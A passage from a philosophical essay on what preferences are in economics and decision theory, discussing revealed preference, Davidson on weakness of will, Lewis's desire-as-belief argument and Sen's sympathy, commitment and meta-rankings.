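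He therefore has to describe the options in more detail, including the caffeine and the meeting. To cover other mornings, he may also need to add whether the milk is running low, whether she is in a hurry, and whether a tea drinker she wants to impress is in the room. Decision theory works with preferences among such detailed options. But when her flatmate explains her behaviour in ordinary terms, he says only that she likes the taste of coffee or wanted to keep her nerves down.

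Thoma uses this mismatch against two kinds of mentalism. Functionalists identify a mental state by its role in producing behaviour, and they say that preferences play the role that desires play in everyday explanations. Thoma replies that those explanations rely on her liking for coffee and her wish to stay calm, and that adding a preference for coffee-without-a-meeting-and-with-enough-milk over the corresponding tea explains nothing further. Others, among whom she includes Hausman, take preferences to be judgments that people reach by weighing considerations and can consciously recall. Thoma replies that on a morning without a meeting she may drink coffee simply because she likes it, without forming any view about meetings. If she had had a meeting, she would have weighed her wish to stay calm against the taste and made a choice, but she sees no reason to think that this weighing also produces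 a finely detailed preference.

On Thoma's view, the preferences in a decision-theoretic model just describe choices. The model can still help explain someone's choice of morning drink by showing which features of the morning affect it, which points to the simpler attitudes that explain the choice.

*Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* objects that Thoma makes "too much of an idealization". Hausman agrees that nobody's everyday preferences are independent of context, but he says the same of choices. We can observe only that Johanna drank, say, coffee on Monday and tea on Tuesday. Contextual details such as the meeting, the milk and the visitor are no more part of that behaviour than of her liking for coffee, so the mismatch between the idealization and everyday preferences doesn't favour a behavioural interpretation.

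This reply only partly succeeds. Thoma can say that the economist supplies the detailed description, and that describing a choice in detail does not imply that the chooser has a detailed mental state. However, attributing a detailed preference to the chooser does imply such a state.

Hausman's other reply is stronger. Thoma says that people prefer what they do *or would* choose, but a hypothetical choice is a prediction about what someone would choose, not a choice. If an economist predicts that Hausman would take toast rather than bran flakes, what makes the prediction true must be a disposition he has now to choose toast if he came to believe that he could have either. Hausman argues that a disposition to choose, when it depends on a belief in this way, is already a preference in the mentalist's sense.

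That argument establishes that the hypothetical version of the theory is about more than behaviour, but not that the disposition is a single attitude with its own detailed content. Johanna's disposition to drink tea before meetings might consist only of her liking for coffee, her wish to stay calm when it matters, and her habit of acting on the stronger of the two. Beck thinks a functionalist should accept this and call the whole mechanism her preference, whether or not she is aware of all its parts.

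### Preference talk as shorthand

Clarke defends a more modest position about what economists commit themselves to when they talk about preferences. On a map of Britain, a blue line between London and Bristol might mean that a motorway links the two cities, and someone can trust the map without believing that motorways are blue lines. Similarly, an economist who accepts a model in which Eve prefers lobster to steak need only believe that Eve would choose in a certain pattern. The economist can still agree with Hausman that Eve's real preferences are states of mind.

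Critics often suspect that this view is a way of protecting economics from psychology. Clarke answers with an imaginary experiment for a soft drinks company. Over a year, researchers offer people pairs of bundles, each with x cans of Coke and y cans of Pepsi, and find that everyone picks the bundle with the higher value of

a ln(x) + (1 − a) ln(y),

where a is a number between 0 and 1 that differs from person to person. For Conor a is 2/3 and for Rose it is 1/4. If they had to choose between eight Cokes with two Pepsis and four cans of each, Conor would take the first bundle (1.62 against 1.39) and Rose the second (1.39 against 1.04). The model says nothing about anyone's mind. But if the researchers discover that the electrical response of people's skin while they drink Coke predicts a, they can use that to test and improve the model. So evidence of any kind can bear on a claim about choices.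 A psychologist who reports that people seldom choose what they most strongly desire, on the other hand, has found nothing wrong with the model, because it makes no claim about desires.

The shorthand is useful when a model predicts choices accurately but misdescribes the psychology behind them. Clarke imagines Adam, who sometimes compulsively buys kitchenware he has no use for, although he would rather rent movies. A model that overstates how much Adam likes kitchenware may predict his monthly spending well. An economist studying the effect of a sales tax can accept the model for that purpose while rejecting it as an account of Adam's psychology.

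Clarke's argument isn't enough to defend the stronger theory. He explicitly sets aside Hausman's objection from belief. He also counts only hypothetical situations in which the agent's ordinary preferences stay the same, and he admits that this rules out defining preference purely in terms of choice. He does show that economists can often ignore the question of what preferences are, but a welfare economist who wants to know whether Adam is better off with the kitchenware can't ignore it.

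### Real states and dispositions

In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2016) argue that economists are describing something real when they talk about preferences and beliefs. They compare these states to electrons and electromagnetic fields, which physicists cannot see either. They say that treating preferences as real fits the best scientific practice better than treating them as redescriptions of behaviour. Tony's case shows why the comparison is appealing, since one ranking, combined with a change in what he believes, explains both why he walked to Pizza Bella Napoli and why he turned round.

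Economists can be mentalists in this sense without studying the brain. Dietrich and List reject the view that economists should explain behaviour by brain processes instead of mental states. Since they identify a preference by the role it plays, they can leave open what it is made of, and Beck argues that this gives them everything Thoma hoped to gain from the black box. Critics of revealed preference theory also say that a preference cannot explain a choice if it is that choice. Vredenburgh (2020) replies in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences* that an explanation can unify many choices instead of citing causes.

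Guala thinks preferences are dispositions that depend on beliefs and can have different causes in different agents. He rejects both sides' assumption that they must be either patterns of behaviour or states of mind. Similarly, glass and dry biscuits are both fragile, but for different physical reasons. A person's disposition to choose one thing over another might come from her feelings and judgments, and a committee's from its members' votes and its rules of procedure. A robot might be disposed to use the nearer of two charging points unless its map marks that one as occupied. If the map is out of date, the robot will make the same kind of mistake as Tony. Guala thinks this variety explains why economists are reluctant to say what preferences are.

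Hausman finds Guala's argument compelling. He concedes that committees, animals and robots can have preferences in this sense, though with a different causal basis from people's, and that his own mentalist view therefore covers only human preferences. This makes it less general than the view that preferences are choices. If a robot that cannot evaluate anything can have preferences that combine with something like beliefs to produce its choices, then a state can play that role without being an evaluation. Hausman therefore needs a further reason to say that people's preferences are evaluations, and it has to come from how people in particular arrive at their rankings.

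### What a choice is evidence of

Thoma, Hausman and Guala disagree about what a preference is, but all three need to know what Tony believed to interpret his choice. Interpreting a label likewise requires knowing what the rater believed. Suppose two raters both mark the locksmith reply as less harmful than the one about forcing the car door. The first thinks a thief could use the method for forcing the door. The second isn't worried about thieves and marks that reply down only because she wrongly believes the metal strip would shatter the window. Their labels are identical, but the second rater would change hers if somebody corrected her.

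What a rater's choice shows also depends on what she believes about the task. She chooses which reply to mark, so marking A shows only that she preferred to mark A, perhaps because she thought it was the accurate answer or because she wanted to keep the job. To infer how she ranks the replies themselves, we have to assume something about what she thought her mark would mean or do. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes a similar point about asking people what they prefer. If we treat their answers as behaviour, we have to allow that other preferences, such as a wish for privacy or status, influenced them. If we treat the answers as reports of what people find in their own minds, we no longer rely on choice alone.

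Even when we know a person's beliefs, his choices don't always reveal his preferences. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, imagine a person whose rule of thumb leads him to consistently pick whatever will make him least happy. His choices satisfy the axioms, so an economist could fit a utility function to them, but it would rank his options in reverse order of how happy they would make him. A rater who always marked the shorter reply in order to finish sooner would leave an equally consistent record.

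## Whether a preference is a judgment that something is better

To keep calling people's preferences evaluations, Hausman has to say what people do that Guala's robot doesn't. His answer depends on whether he uses "evaluation" in the stronger or the weaker sense.

On the strong reading, to prefer x to y is to judge that x is better than y by some standard, so a preference is a normative judgment. On the weak reading, a preference is any ranking that influences choice, and it need not be a judgment. Judgments about what is better can help cause such a ranking, as can habit, hunger and the position of a jar on a shelf.

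Hausman's dog Itzhak ranks ground beef above dry food and eats accordingly, which is enough for a preference on the weak reading. On the strong reading, he has a preference only if dogs can judge that one food is better than another. The same difficulty arises with people. Suppose Delia always takes an aisle seat at the cinema and has never thought about why. A defender of the strong reading can say that she judges aisle seats to be better without putting it into words, but if her habit is the only evidence for this judgment, the defender has just relabeled the habit as a judgment.

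The readings also differ over where a mistake lies. Suppose Delia sits on the aisle because she wrongly thinks she can see more of the screen from there. Her preference may be a false judgment on the strong reading, but on the weak reading it is a ranking that rests on a false belief and is itself neither true nor false.

People who write about preference readily adopt the strong reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classifies preferences as evaluations because they "concern matters of value", typically in connection with what someone should do. Lehtinen took Hausman to mean that preferences are closer to judgments than to feelings. Erik Angner read Hausman the same way and thought he was wrong.

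### Angner's five charges

In *What Preferences Really Are*, Angner denies that economists think of preferences as judgments about what is better all things considered, and he denies that they should. He was responding to Hausman's remark that complete and transitive preferences would require a great deal of weighing. Angner took this remark as a theory that people form preferences by comparing the alternatives in one respect after another and then combining the results.

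He made five charges against it.

1. The structure of standard economic theory gives little reason to think that preferences are total evaluations, or that people build them out of partial ones.
2. The economists who put that theory together after the Second World War treated preferences as primitives, meaning starting points that the theory does not explain. They firmly rejected attempts to trace preferences to anything subjective.
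3. What economists do in practice provides little evidence of exhaustive evaluation.
4. Cognitive science, with support from evolutionary considerations, has come close to refuting the idea that preferences take so much thought.
5. When economists do model how preferences form and change, the people in their models do not combine large numbers of partial evaluations.

Angner cites studies of how ants and honeybees choose nest sites, and a 1980 paper by the psychologist Robert Zajonc subtitled "Preferences Need No Inferences". This evidence counts more against elaborate weighing than against judgment, since someone can judge at a glance that one line is longer than another. Preferences could therefore still be judgments, even though people often form them quickly and without working anything out. But their doing so makes it harder to believe that preferences are judgments about *everything*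 relevant to a choice.

Angner also thinks that economists don't need what Hausman was looking for, because preferences in economics require no explicit definition. Modern axioms for geometry, for comparison, use the words "point" and "line" without defining them, and the words can refer to anything that satisfies the axioms. Similarly, an economist can state the conditions that preferences meet and use them to predict choices without defining "preference". Angner nevertheless credits Hausman with "a useful model of the theory". Dots and pencil strokes are a useful model of geometry in one sense, because they help a student see what the axioms mean, though the axioms are not about pencil marks. Judgments of what is better might help an economics student in the same way.

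This view of the axioms is attractive, but the axioms leave a great deal open. Hausman points out that people who consistently sought pain and suffering for themselves could satisfy them as easily as people who pursued their own interests. Economists add further claims, such as that preferences are choices, and some of these claims conflict with how economists use the concept of preference. Hausman thinks an explicit definition is worth having because it makes such conflicts easier to find.

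### The price of the weak reading

Hausman's 2023 reply adopts the weak reading, on which preferences can be evaluations without being stable or rational. He adds that nobody ranks all the alternatives completely and transitively, so there is no theory of how people do it, and economists need not supply one.

Hausman believes this answers every charge except the second. On that one, he agrees that Paul Samuelson and others tried to keep subjective considerations out of economics, but he thinks they were mistaken about what their own practice required. Once the misunderstanding is cleared up, he sees nothing in his definition for Angner to object to. He may be right, but mainly because his definition now commits him to much less.

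If preferences are not judgments that something is better, we lose, among other things, Broome's argument for transitivity, which relies on the logic of "better than". If Delia merely has a ranking that influences her choices, that logic does not commit her to anything. Hausman can still appeal to the money pump argument, but it shows only that intransitive preferences could lose her money, not that they are inconsistent.

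We also can no longer infer what someone thinks is better from what she prefers. Delia prefers the aisle, but she may have no opinion about the merits of aisle seats, so an adviser who wants to know her opinion will have to ask her for it.

The inference also fails in the other direction. A man might judge Bach a better composer than any pop group but play only pop, whatever recordings he owned. On the weak reading, his judgment about Bach isn't a preference for listening to Bach, since it has no influence on what he plays, though it may influence other choices, such as what he recommends to a student. A defender of the preferentist reading of feedback data therefore needs to show more than that a label expresses a comparative judgment, because on Hausman's current definition such a judgment is not necessarily a preference.

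### Acting against one's better judgment

A philosopher might still hold that a preference is a judgment that something is better, even if economists use the word differently. The difficulty is that people sometimes judge one option to be better and choose another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* explains that a person's "better judgment" here means her judgment about which option is better overall, which need not be an especially good judgment. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates denies that anyone ever acts against their better judgment.

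In a 1970 paper on how weakness of will is possible, Donald Davidson was certain that people sometimes act against their own better judgment. He describes relaxing in bed after a hard day and remembering that he hasn't brushed his teeth. His teeth are strong, so missing one night will hardly matter, whereas getting up will spoil his calm and perhaps his sleep. He judges that, everything considered, he would do better to stay in bed. But he feels so strongly that he ought to brush his teeth that he gets up and does it. Davidson chose a case in which a person acts from a sense of duty when he judges the pleasant option better, in order to separate weakness of will from giving in to temptation.

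He found three claims hard to deny, although together they look inconsistent.

- If someone wants to do x more than y and believes he is free to do either, then he does x if he intentionally does either of them.
- If someone judges that it would be better to do x than y, then he wants to do x more than y.
- People sometimes act intentionally against their better judgment.

If the man's preference was his better judgment, as the strong reading suggests, then he preferred to stay in bed, knew that he could, and got up anyway. On that reading, preferences don't always determine choices, and an economist who knew his preferences, beliefs and constraints would have wrongly predicted that he would stay in bed.

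If the man's preference was instead whatever ranking moved him, which is Hausman's answer for the purposes of economics, then he preferred to brush his teeth. This answer preserves the link between preference and choice. But he judged at the time that staying in bed was better, so his preference was not his judgment of which option was better.

Davidson's own solution offers a third candidate, because he thinks the man made two judgments. He compares practical reasoning with forecasting the weather. A falling barometer makes rain likely, and a red sky at night makes it unlikely. On an evening with both, a forecaster who considered each sign alone could conclude both that it will almost certainly rain and that it almost certainly won't. She avoids the contradiction by treating each conclusion as a claim about what one piece of evidence supports. In the same way, the man can judge that getting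 up is better in view of his teeth, and that staying in bed is better in view of his sleep.

According to Davidson, a judgment made "all things considered" has this form too, because its conclusion is conditional on all the reasons the man has. The judgment that goes with wanting and acting, that getting up is better, is unconditional. So the man can judge, without contradicting himself, that everything he believes and values supports staying in bed and also that getting up is better, and all three claims can be true. He is still irrational, because he violates what Davidson calls the principle of continence, that one should perform the action judged best on the basis of all the available relevant reasons.

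If the preference is the unconditional judgment, then a preference is a judgment, and it determines choice. But it is hard to find evidence that the man made this judgment. As he walks to the bathroom, he would sincerely say that he would do better to be in bed. We attribute the opposite judgment to him only because he got up, so calling it a judgment adds little to saying that some ranking moved him. *Plato, Hare and Davidson on akrasia* (1980) argues that Davidson merely rephrased the problem of akrasia, or weakness of will. It argues for rejecting the second claim, the step from judging something better to wanting it more. According to the paper, Plato accepted that step because he thought people were predominantly self-interested, and the moral philosopher R. M. Hare accepted it because he thought evaluative judgments imply desires.

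Davidson anticipated this, suggesting that people who say they think they ought to do something but don't want to may mean by "ought" only what their community's standards require, or by "want" only what attracts them selfishly. He conceded that this defence is hard to make conclusive without assuming what he had to prove. The man in bed makes it harder still, because he was not reporting a rule of his community, since any such rule favoured brushing. The simplest description is that he judged one thing better and was more strongly moved to do the other. If so, a total ranking that always matches choice cannot consist of a person's judgments about what is better.

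### Better by what standard?

Apart from weakness of will, it is hard to say what the judgment means. Suppose a head teacher is choosing between two applicants, one who explains things more clearly and one who knows more. She concludes that the clearer one is better, all things considered. The philosopher Ruth Chang has asked what gives such a conclusion its content. A list of the things that matter doesn't settle how much each matters relative to the others. Adding another item wouldn't help, because the head teacher would have to weigh that too.

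Chang answers that these judgments depend on a more comprehensive value that includes the competing considerations as parts. In the head teacher's case, the obvious candidate is being a good teacher. Someone who understands what a good teacher is has some idea of how much extra learning could make up for muddled explanations. Often the comprehensive value has no name. For example, there is no everyday word for the value by which an undisturbed evening is worth more than one night's brushing.

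Chang's question raises a problem for combining the strong reading with Hausman's idea of a total ranking. A total ranking weights each consideration by how much it moves the agent. If those weights also settle what "better, all things considered" means, then the head teacher cannot give clarity too much weight, since the weight she gives it is by definition the right one. Her judgment that the clearer applicant is better then means only that she ranks him higher, and the strong reading becomes the weak one. To keep the two readings distinct, we need a standard that she could misapply. People seem to have such standards in mind when they say that they let a good interview count for too much, but neither the axioms of choice nor the fact that an agent chose supplies one.

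### Lewis's argument against desire as belief

Davidson admits that the man who brushed his teeth was irrational, so a defender of the strong reading might restrict it to rational people. The philosopher David Lewis argued in two papers, from 1988 and 1996, that even rational people's desires do not always match their beliefs about what is good. He was defending a view he took from Hume, that beliefs and desires are separate states with no necessary connection.

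Lewis imagines a voter on a hiring committee who would love to have Neiss as a colleague and wants nothing to do with Meane. But the voter believes it would be good, all things considered, for Meane to get the job, and votes for Meane. A belief seems to have moved him against all his desires. Lewis answers that some desires are warm and others cold. The voter's desire to hire the best candidate gives him no pleasure, but it is still a desire. An opponent can accept this and add that the cold desire is just the belief that hiring Meane would be good.

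Lewis made the opponent's view precise enough to test. Let V(A) be how strongly a rational person desires that A be true, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let C(A) be how confident she is that A is true. Let Å, pronounced "A halo", be the proposition that A is good. The desire-as-belief thesis is that, for every proposition A,

V(A) = C(Å).

Under the thesis, a voter who is 70 per cent confident that it would be good for Meane to get the job desires it to degree 0.7. The thesis also covers preferences, because in the decision theory Lewis used, someone prefers A to B just when V(A) is greater than V(B). *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) points out that Å could equally be the proposition that A would satisfy the person's own considered desires, so the thesis isn't confined to objective goodness. It requires only that a desire and the corresponding belief match in strength, not that they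 be the same state. But if they can fail to match in a rational person, they can't be the same state.

The argument has four steps.

1. The equation holds for a rational person both before and after she learns something.
2. Learning that A is true does not change how much she desires A. Lewis's critics call this assumption invariance.
3. Once she has learned that A is true, her confidence in Å is C(Å given A). By the equation, this is now her desire for A.
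4. Her desire for A was C(Å) before and has not changed, so C(Å given A) = C(Å).

In other words, Å has to be independent of A. Learning that Meane has got the job must leave the voter exactly as confident as before that it is good for Meane to get it. A person's beliefs might happen to meet this condition, but they will not generally keep meeting it as she learns more. *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'* (Campbell 2017) describes the kind of learning that breaks it. For example, a voter might start out equally confident in each of the four possibilities, then learn from a reliable source that at least one of A and Å is true.

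| | Before | After learning "A or Å" |
|---|---|---|
| A is true and good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| A is true and not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| A is false but would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| A is false and would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |
| **C(Å)** | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| **C(Å given A)** | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The news rules out the fourth possibility, and the voter divides its probability of 1/4 equally among the other three. Hiring Meane is good in two of these, so C(Å) rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Among the possibilities in which Meane is hired, the probability is still split equally between good and not good. The equation therefore requires V(A) to be 2/3, but together with invariance it also requires C(Å) to equal C(Å given A), which is still 1/2.

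Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, give an example in which the numbers move in the opposite direction. If the voter learns instead that A and Å are not both true, C(Å) falls to 1/3 and C(Å given A) falls to zero. The gaps are large enough that weakening the thesis doesn't save it, and Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, note that near-equality and mere proportionality also fail. The voter could avoid the contradiction by refusing to revise her beliefs in the standard way when she gets evidence, but Lewis thought it more reasonable to give up the thesis, and few would disagree.

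### Replies to Lewis, and what survives

Invariance is the most doubtful premise. According to *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*, it conflicts with the theory that Lewis was using, which comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. On the usual interpretation of Jeffrey's theory, V(A) measures how welcome the news that A is true would be. The news that Meane either will or won't get the job is no news at all, so its value stays fixed, by convention at zero. It is also an average of the values of the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

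V(A) × C(A) + V(not-A) × C(not-A) = 0.

Suppose that hiring Meane is always worth 20 points more to the voter than not hiring him. (Unlike Lewis's scale, this one has zero in the middle.) If she thinks the two outcomes are equally likely, hiring him has a value of 10 and not hiring him has a value of −10. If she becomes 90 per cent sure that he will get the job, the values are 2 and −18. As she approaches certainty, the value of the news that he got it approaches zero, because she expected it. Socrates makes a similar point in Plato's *Symposium* when he says that people desire only what they do not already have.

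Invariance sounds more plausible if V(A) measures how good the voter takes A to be, since she needn't think less of Meane's appointment once she is certain of it. But Lewis needed a premise about the quantity in his chosen theory, so his argument as he gave it fails. This does not save the thesis he attacked, because *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* goes on to refute, without assuming invariance, every version with only two levels of goodness, good and not good.

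Bradley and List try to keep both the thesis and invariance by separating facts from values. They describe each possible world as a pair, with one part giving all the facts and the other all the truths about what is good. They assume that a person's confidence in a pair is her confidence in the facts multiplied by her confidence in the values. Learning a pure fact then never changes her views about value, and if Å is purely about value, it stays independent of A however many facts she learns. Lewis's troublesome news, "A or Å", mixes fact and value, so learning it isn't learning a pure fact.

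Bradley and List think invariance stops being plausible when facts and values are correlated in someone's mind. They imagine judging athletes by their results in the decathlon. Someone who is poor at the 100 metres and good at the high jump will prefer worlds in which jumping counts for more in making a good athlete. If she learns that she will run well, contrary to her expectations, she might prefer the opposite. Learning a fact about her own performance would then change how she ranks worlds that differ in value, and she doesn't seem to be making a mistake.

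Their construction works, but it covers few of the things people ordinarily have preferences about. Whether it would be good for Meane to get the job depends partly on whether he can teach. The voter's confidence in Å will therefore change when she learns about his teaching, even if her values don't, so Å is not purely about value. Bradley and List acknowledge that the thesis is most defensible when A is a complete description of the facts, and that desire and belief may otherwise differ. Hausman's idealized preferences also rank complete states of the world. But judging one complete world better than another is very different from judging Meane the better candidate.

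Hájek and Pettit don't dispute Lewis's premises, but they question whether Å has to be the same proposition throughout. When the voter learns "A or Å", her confidence in the old Å rises to 2/3, but the proposition that A is good might now be a different one, in which her confidence is 1/2. Words like "I" and "here" similarly pick out different things on different occasions. Lewis had considered this reply and thought it too easy. For almost any degree of desire, we can find *some* proposition that the person believes to the same degree, but nothing entitles us to call it the proposition that A is good.

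Hájek and Pettit reply that several established theories supply a reason. On one of them, "A is good" means that the speaker approves of A, so what the sentence expresses depends on who says it. The usual objection is that two people arguing about whether A is good would then not be disagreeing, since one reports her approval and the other his disapproval. Hájek and Pettit answer that if both assume they share the same basic attitudes, a difference between them suggests that someone has made a mistake, which gives them something to discuss. Even if they are right, this theory does little to help the strong reading. My belief that I approve of A is about my attitude to A. If my preferences are among the attitudes that the belief describes, they can't also consist of that belief.

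Campbell proposes that Å is a disguised conditional. He argues that if the desire-as-belief thesis is true, a person's confidence that A is good must equal her confidence that something good obtains, given A. Conditioning on A a second time changes nothing, so independence can never fail, and the table above begs the question by treating A and Å as separate propositions. He admits that Lewis could have answered with his earlier argument that no proposition can have a probability that always matches a conditional probability in this way. But Campbell regards the results of that earlier work as controversial, and notes that an argument relying on them would be different from the one Lewis gave.

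Huw Price's simpler proposal makes the condition explicit: V(A) = C(Å given A). In the table, this gives 1/2 both before and after the news. Lewis did not think this version inconsistent, but he objected that it measures every rational person's desires by her confidence that the same objective good will come about, which he considered the wrong kind of opposition to Hume. Campbell replies that each person could have her own standard of good. Whether the standard is shared or personal, the voter's preference for Meane over Neiss corresponds to two conditional degrees of confidence, one for each appointment, and she needn't also believe that Meane's appointment would be better.

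Another response is that Lewis's agents are too idealized to tell us about people. *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory* (1997) proves a stronger version of his result and then offers three ways out: hold that the refutation applies only to hyper-idealized rational agents, adopt a version of causal decision theory, or deny that decision theory can express the anti-Humean's view at all. The first may help someone who cares about the psychology of ordinary people. It is less useful for interpreting economists' axioms, because complete and transitive preferences also belong to idealized agents.

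The proposal that has held up best ties desire to an estimate of how good a thing is, rather than to confidence that it is good. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, holds that a rational person desires a thing to a degree equal to its expected goodness, which is the average of how good it might be, weighted by how likely she thinks each possibility is. He argues that this view is consistent with decision theory, that Hume's followers and opponents should both accept it, and that neither side needs desire as belief. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* accepts that the view is consistent with decision theory, provided that what the propositions about value express is not fixed. On the same condition, it also defends a version of desire as belief with many levels of goodness.

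Suppose a doctor is choosing between two treatments for a rash. A cream is certain to bring partial relief, worth 5. A pill has a 90 per cent chance of curing the rash, worth 10, and otherwise does nothing. The doctor is certain that the cream will do some good and only 90 per cent confident that the pill will, so the simple desire-as-belief thesis implies that she prefers the cream. But the pill's expected goodness is 9 and the cream's is 5, so by that measure she should prefer the pill, as most people would.

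Now suppose that in the remaining 10 per cent of cases the pill kills the patient. The doctor still thinks the pill will probably turn out better than the cream, but she is right to prefer the cream. So preferring x to y doesn't require believing that x will turn out better than y. A defender of the strong reading could reply that she judges the cream to be the better *choice*, given what she knows. She could well make that judgment, and in a careful doctor it may produce the preference. But her preference could also come directly from her fear of killing someone and her estimate of the odds, without any judgment about which choice is better.

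## Whether duty and moral judgment belong inside preference

A preference need not be a judgment that something is better, but Hausman thinks people's moral judgments help form their preferences whenever those judgments influence what they do. Amartya Sen disagrees, because people sometimes do what they think is right when they would rather do something else. He doubts that one ranking can describe both what they do and what they would rather do.

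Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, begins with the economist Francis Edgeworth, who wrote in 1881 that economics assumes "every agent is actuated only by self-interest". Edgeworth himself thought that most people mixed self-interest with some concern for the general good, but that self-interest dominated in war and trade. Sen points out that people also act for the sake of their families, friends, neighbours and social class, so traders may have motives other than self-interest even if they don't aim at the general good.

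Economists can also make egoism true by definition. Sen calls this "definitional egoism" and notes that Joseph Butler was already arguing against the idea in the eighteenth century. If utility just represents the preferences that a person's choices reveal, anyone who chooses consistently will appear to maximize her own utility, whether she is an egoist, an altruist or a militant acting for her class. Her consistency therefore doesn't show that she was acting in her own interest.

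This mistake is easy to make because the two meanings of "preference" that Sen named, choice and expected advantage, agree as long as people choose only what they think is best for themselves.

### Sympathy and commitment

Sen describes two ways concern for others can affect what people do. If learning that others are being tortured makes someone feel sick, she has sympathy for them. If it doesn't make her feel worse off, but she thinks torture is wrong and is ready to do something to stop it, she has a commitment. Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, count narrow self-interest as a third motive in Sen's essay.

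Sen regards acting on sympathy as egoistic in one respect, since the sympathetic person's own welfare rises when the other person's suffering ends. An economist can therefore allow for some sympathy and still rank a person's options by how well off that person expects each to leave her. Commitment is harder to fit into this ranking because, in the clearest cases, someone acting on a commitment chooses an option that she expects to leave her worse off than another available option.

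Sen's best-known illustration involves two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first complains, the second asks which he would have taken, and the first says the smaller one. The second replies that he has no reason to complain, since that is the one he got. Sen thinks this reply would be fair if the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, because he would then have been happy to see the other enjoy the large one. But if he would have taken it because he thought it wrong to grab the larger, he would have made a sacrifice, and he is free to resent a companion who made none.

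The philosopher Geoffrey Brennan doubts that this example demonstrates commitment. *Sen's Apples* responds by treating this kind of commitment as following a social norm at one's own expense. This seems the best reading of the boy's complaint. Under the norm, neither boy should take the larger apple for himself, and the first boy can care about obeying it without caring about ending up with the smaller one. Like Erna, who politely declined the last apple in the bowl, he cares about who chose.

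Expected sacrifice isn't a reliable test of commitment, however. Someone who campaigns against torture on principle might also enjoy the campaign, and might feel terrible if she stayed at home. Sen allows for such cases, and counts her as committed if she would still have campaigned had it stopped being the best option for her. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen’s concept of sympathy*, similarly concludes that sympathy and commitment differ in the reason that motivates the choice, not in how much welfare the person expects from it. On this account, measuring how happy the campaigner is afterwards can't tell us which motive she acted on.

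Peacock also finds both contemplative and active sympathy in Sen's essay, and treats the contemplative kind as more basic. Someone can be distressed by another person's suffering without doing anything about it, perhaps because nothing can be done. Peacock argues that whether altruism belongs with sympathy or with commitment depends on how we define altruism. A woman who gives to a beggar because she can't bear to see him cold is an altruist on some definitions, but on others only someone who is left worse off by giving is an altruist.

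### One ranking or several

We can set out Sen's case against a single ranking in four steps.

1. People sometimes act on a commitment and choose what they expect to be worse for them.
2. When they do, a ranking that matches their choices differs from a ranking by expected advantage.
3. Economists use one ranking to represent both a person's choices and her interests.
4. So that ranking misrepresents either her choices or her interests.

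Hausman can accept the first two steps. He rejects the third as an account of what economists mean by "preference", and lists the view that preferences coincide with expected self-interested benefit among the common mistakes about them. In his example, Abigail wants the Republicans to regain a majority in the Senate. She may be rightly convinced that control of the Senate will not affect her interests, or even that she would do better under the Democrats, and still prefer a Republican majority without contradicting herself.

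Abigail's case and Edgeworth's principle both show that "prefers" does not mean "expects to be better off with". If it did, nobody could seriously ask whether people prefer only what benefits them. Decancq further supports Hausman by citing a 2012 study in which Benjamin and colleagues identified the happiness of one's family as a major component of individual welfare. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because a father who is happier when his children are happy has sympathy for them in Sen's sense, and a ranking by his own expected welfare can take that into account.

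Sen has a stronger case on the separate question of whether economists have actually used one ranking for both purposes. He quotes a textbook by Arrow and Hahn that describes a long tradition of economists who studied economies "motivated by self-interest". Welfare economists also often treat satisfying people's preferences as making them better off. Hausman's definition gives economists a way to avoid the confusion, but they may not have used it.

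Hausman's other reply is that a total ranking already includes any principles that influence the person's choices. Sen can agree that such a ranking exists whenever someone's choices are consistent. He objects to expecting the same ranking to also show her interests and her idea of what she ought to do. "Can one preference ordering do all these things?" he asks, in a passage that *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012) quotes. Sen thinks a person who makes consistent choices but has no use for the distinctions between these things must be a bit of a fool, and his essay's title refers to such a person.

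*Rational Fools* proposes replacing the single ranking with a structure that includes meta-rankings, or rankings of rankings. Suppose Leila receives a bonus and could spend it on a holiday, help her brother with his debts or donate to a famine fund. Her brother might repay her one day, and his relief would make her very happy. Donating to the fund would not make her happier, but she thinks she ought to do it.

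| How Leila ranks the three uses | First | Second | Third | Moral place of this ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By her own interests, ignoring sympathy | Holiday | Brother | Famine fund | Fourth |
| By her own welfare, including sympathy | Brother | Holiday | Famine fund | Third |
| As she would actually choose | Brother | Famine fund | Holiday | Second |
| As she thinks morally best | Famine fund | Brother | Holiday | First |

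The last column is Leila's meta-ranking, which expresses moral views that the bottom row alone does not. For example, it ranks someone who acts out of sympathy as morally better than someone who ignores it, although both would put helping the famine fund last. Leila might not expect to live by the bottom row, but she could also use the meta-ranking to set a realistic aim, such as not slipping back from the third row to the second.

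Hausman could accept all of this. He could describe the first two rows as partial rankings, the third as Leila's preferences and the fourth as her moral judgment. But he rejects calling them all preferences, because he thinks this would spoil economists' simple model of choice. Decancq reports that Sen wants several concepts of preference in order to discourage an overly simple view of evaluation and choice. So far, they disagree largely about which words would be most useful to economists.

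### Choosing against one's own goals

In a 1985 article, Sen distinguished two assumptions that economists tend to treat as one. The first, self-welfare goal, is that a person's only goal is her own welfare. The second, self-goal choice, is that she always chooses in pursuit of her own goals, whatever they are. A nurse who ruins her health looking after patients violates self-welfare goal, but she doesn't violate self-goal choice if her patients' recovery is what she wants most.

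Peacock explains in *Conclusion* that the commitment Sen described in *Rational Fools* became, in Sen's later scheme, the kind that violates self-welfare goal. Peacock also notes that Sen describes violations of self-goal choice in language very similar to what he had used earlier for acting on an "as-if" ranking.

For example, suppose two farmers share a well during a drought. Each can save more of her crop by drawing freely, whatever the other does, but if both draw freely, the well runs dry and both lose more than if both had rationed. Games with this structure are called prisoner's dilemmas. Suppose each farmer instead follows a moral rule and acts *as if* she ranked both of them rationing above every other outcome. Both then ration, and both do better by their true rankings than if they had acted on those rankings.

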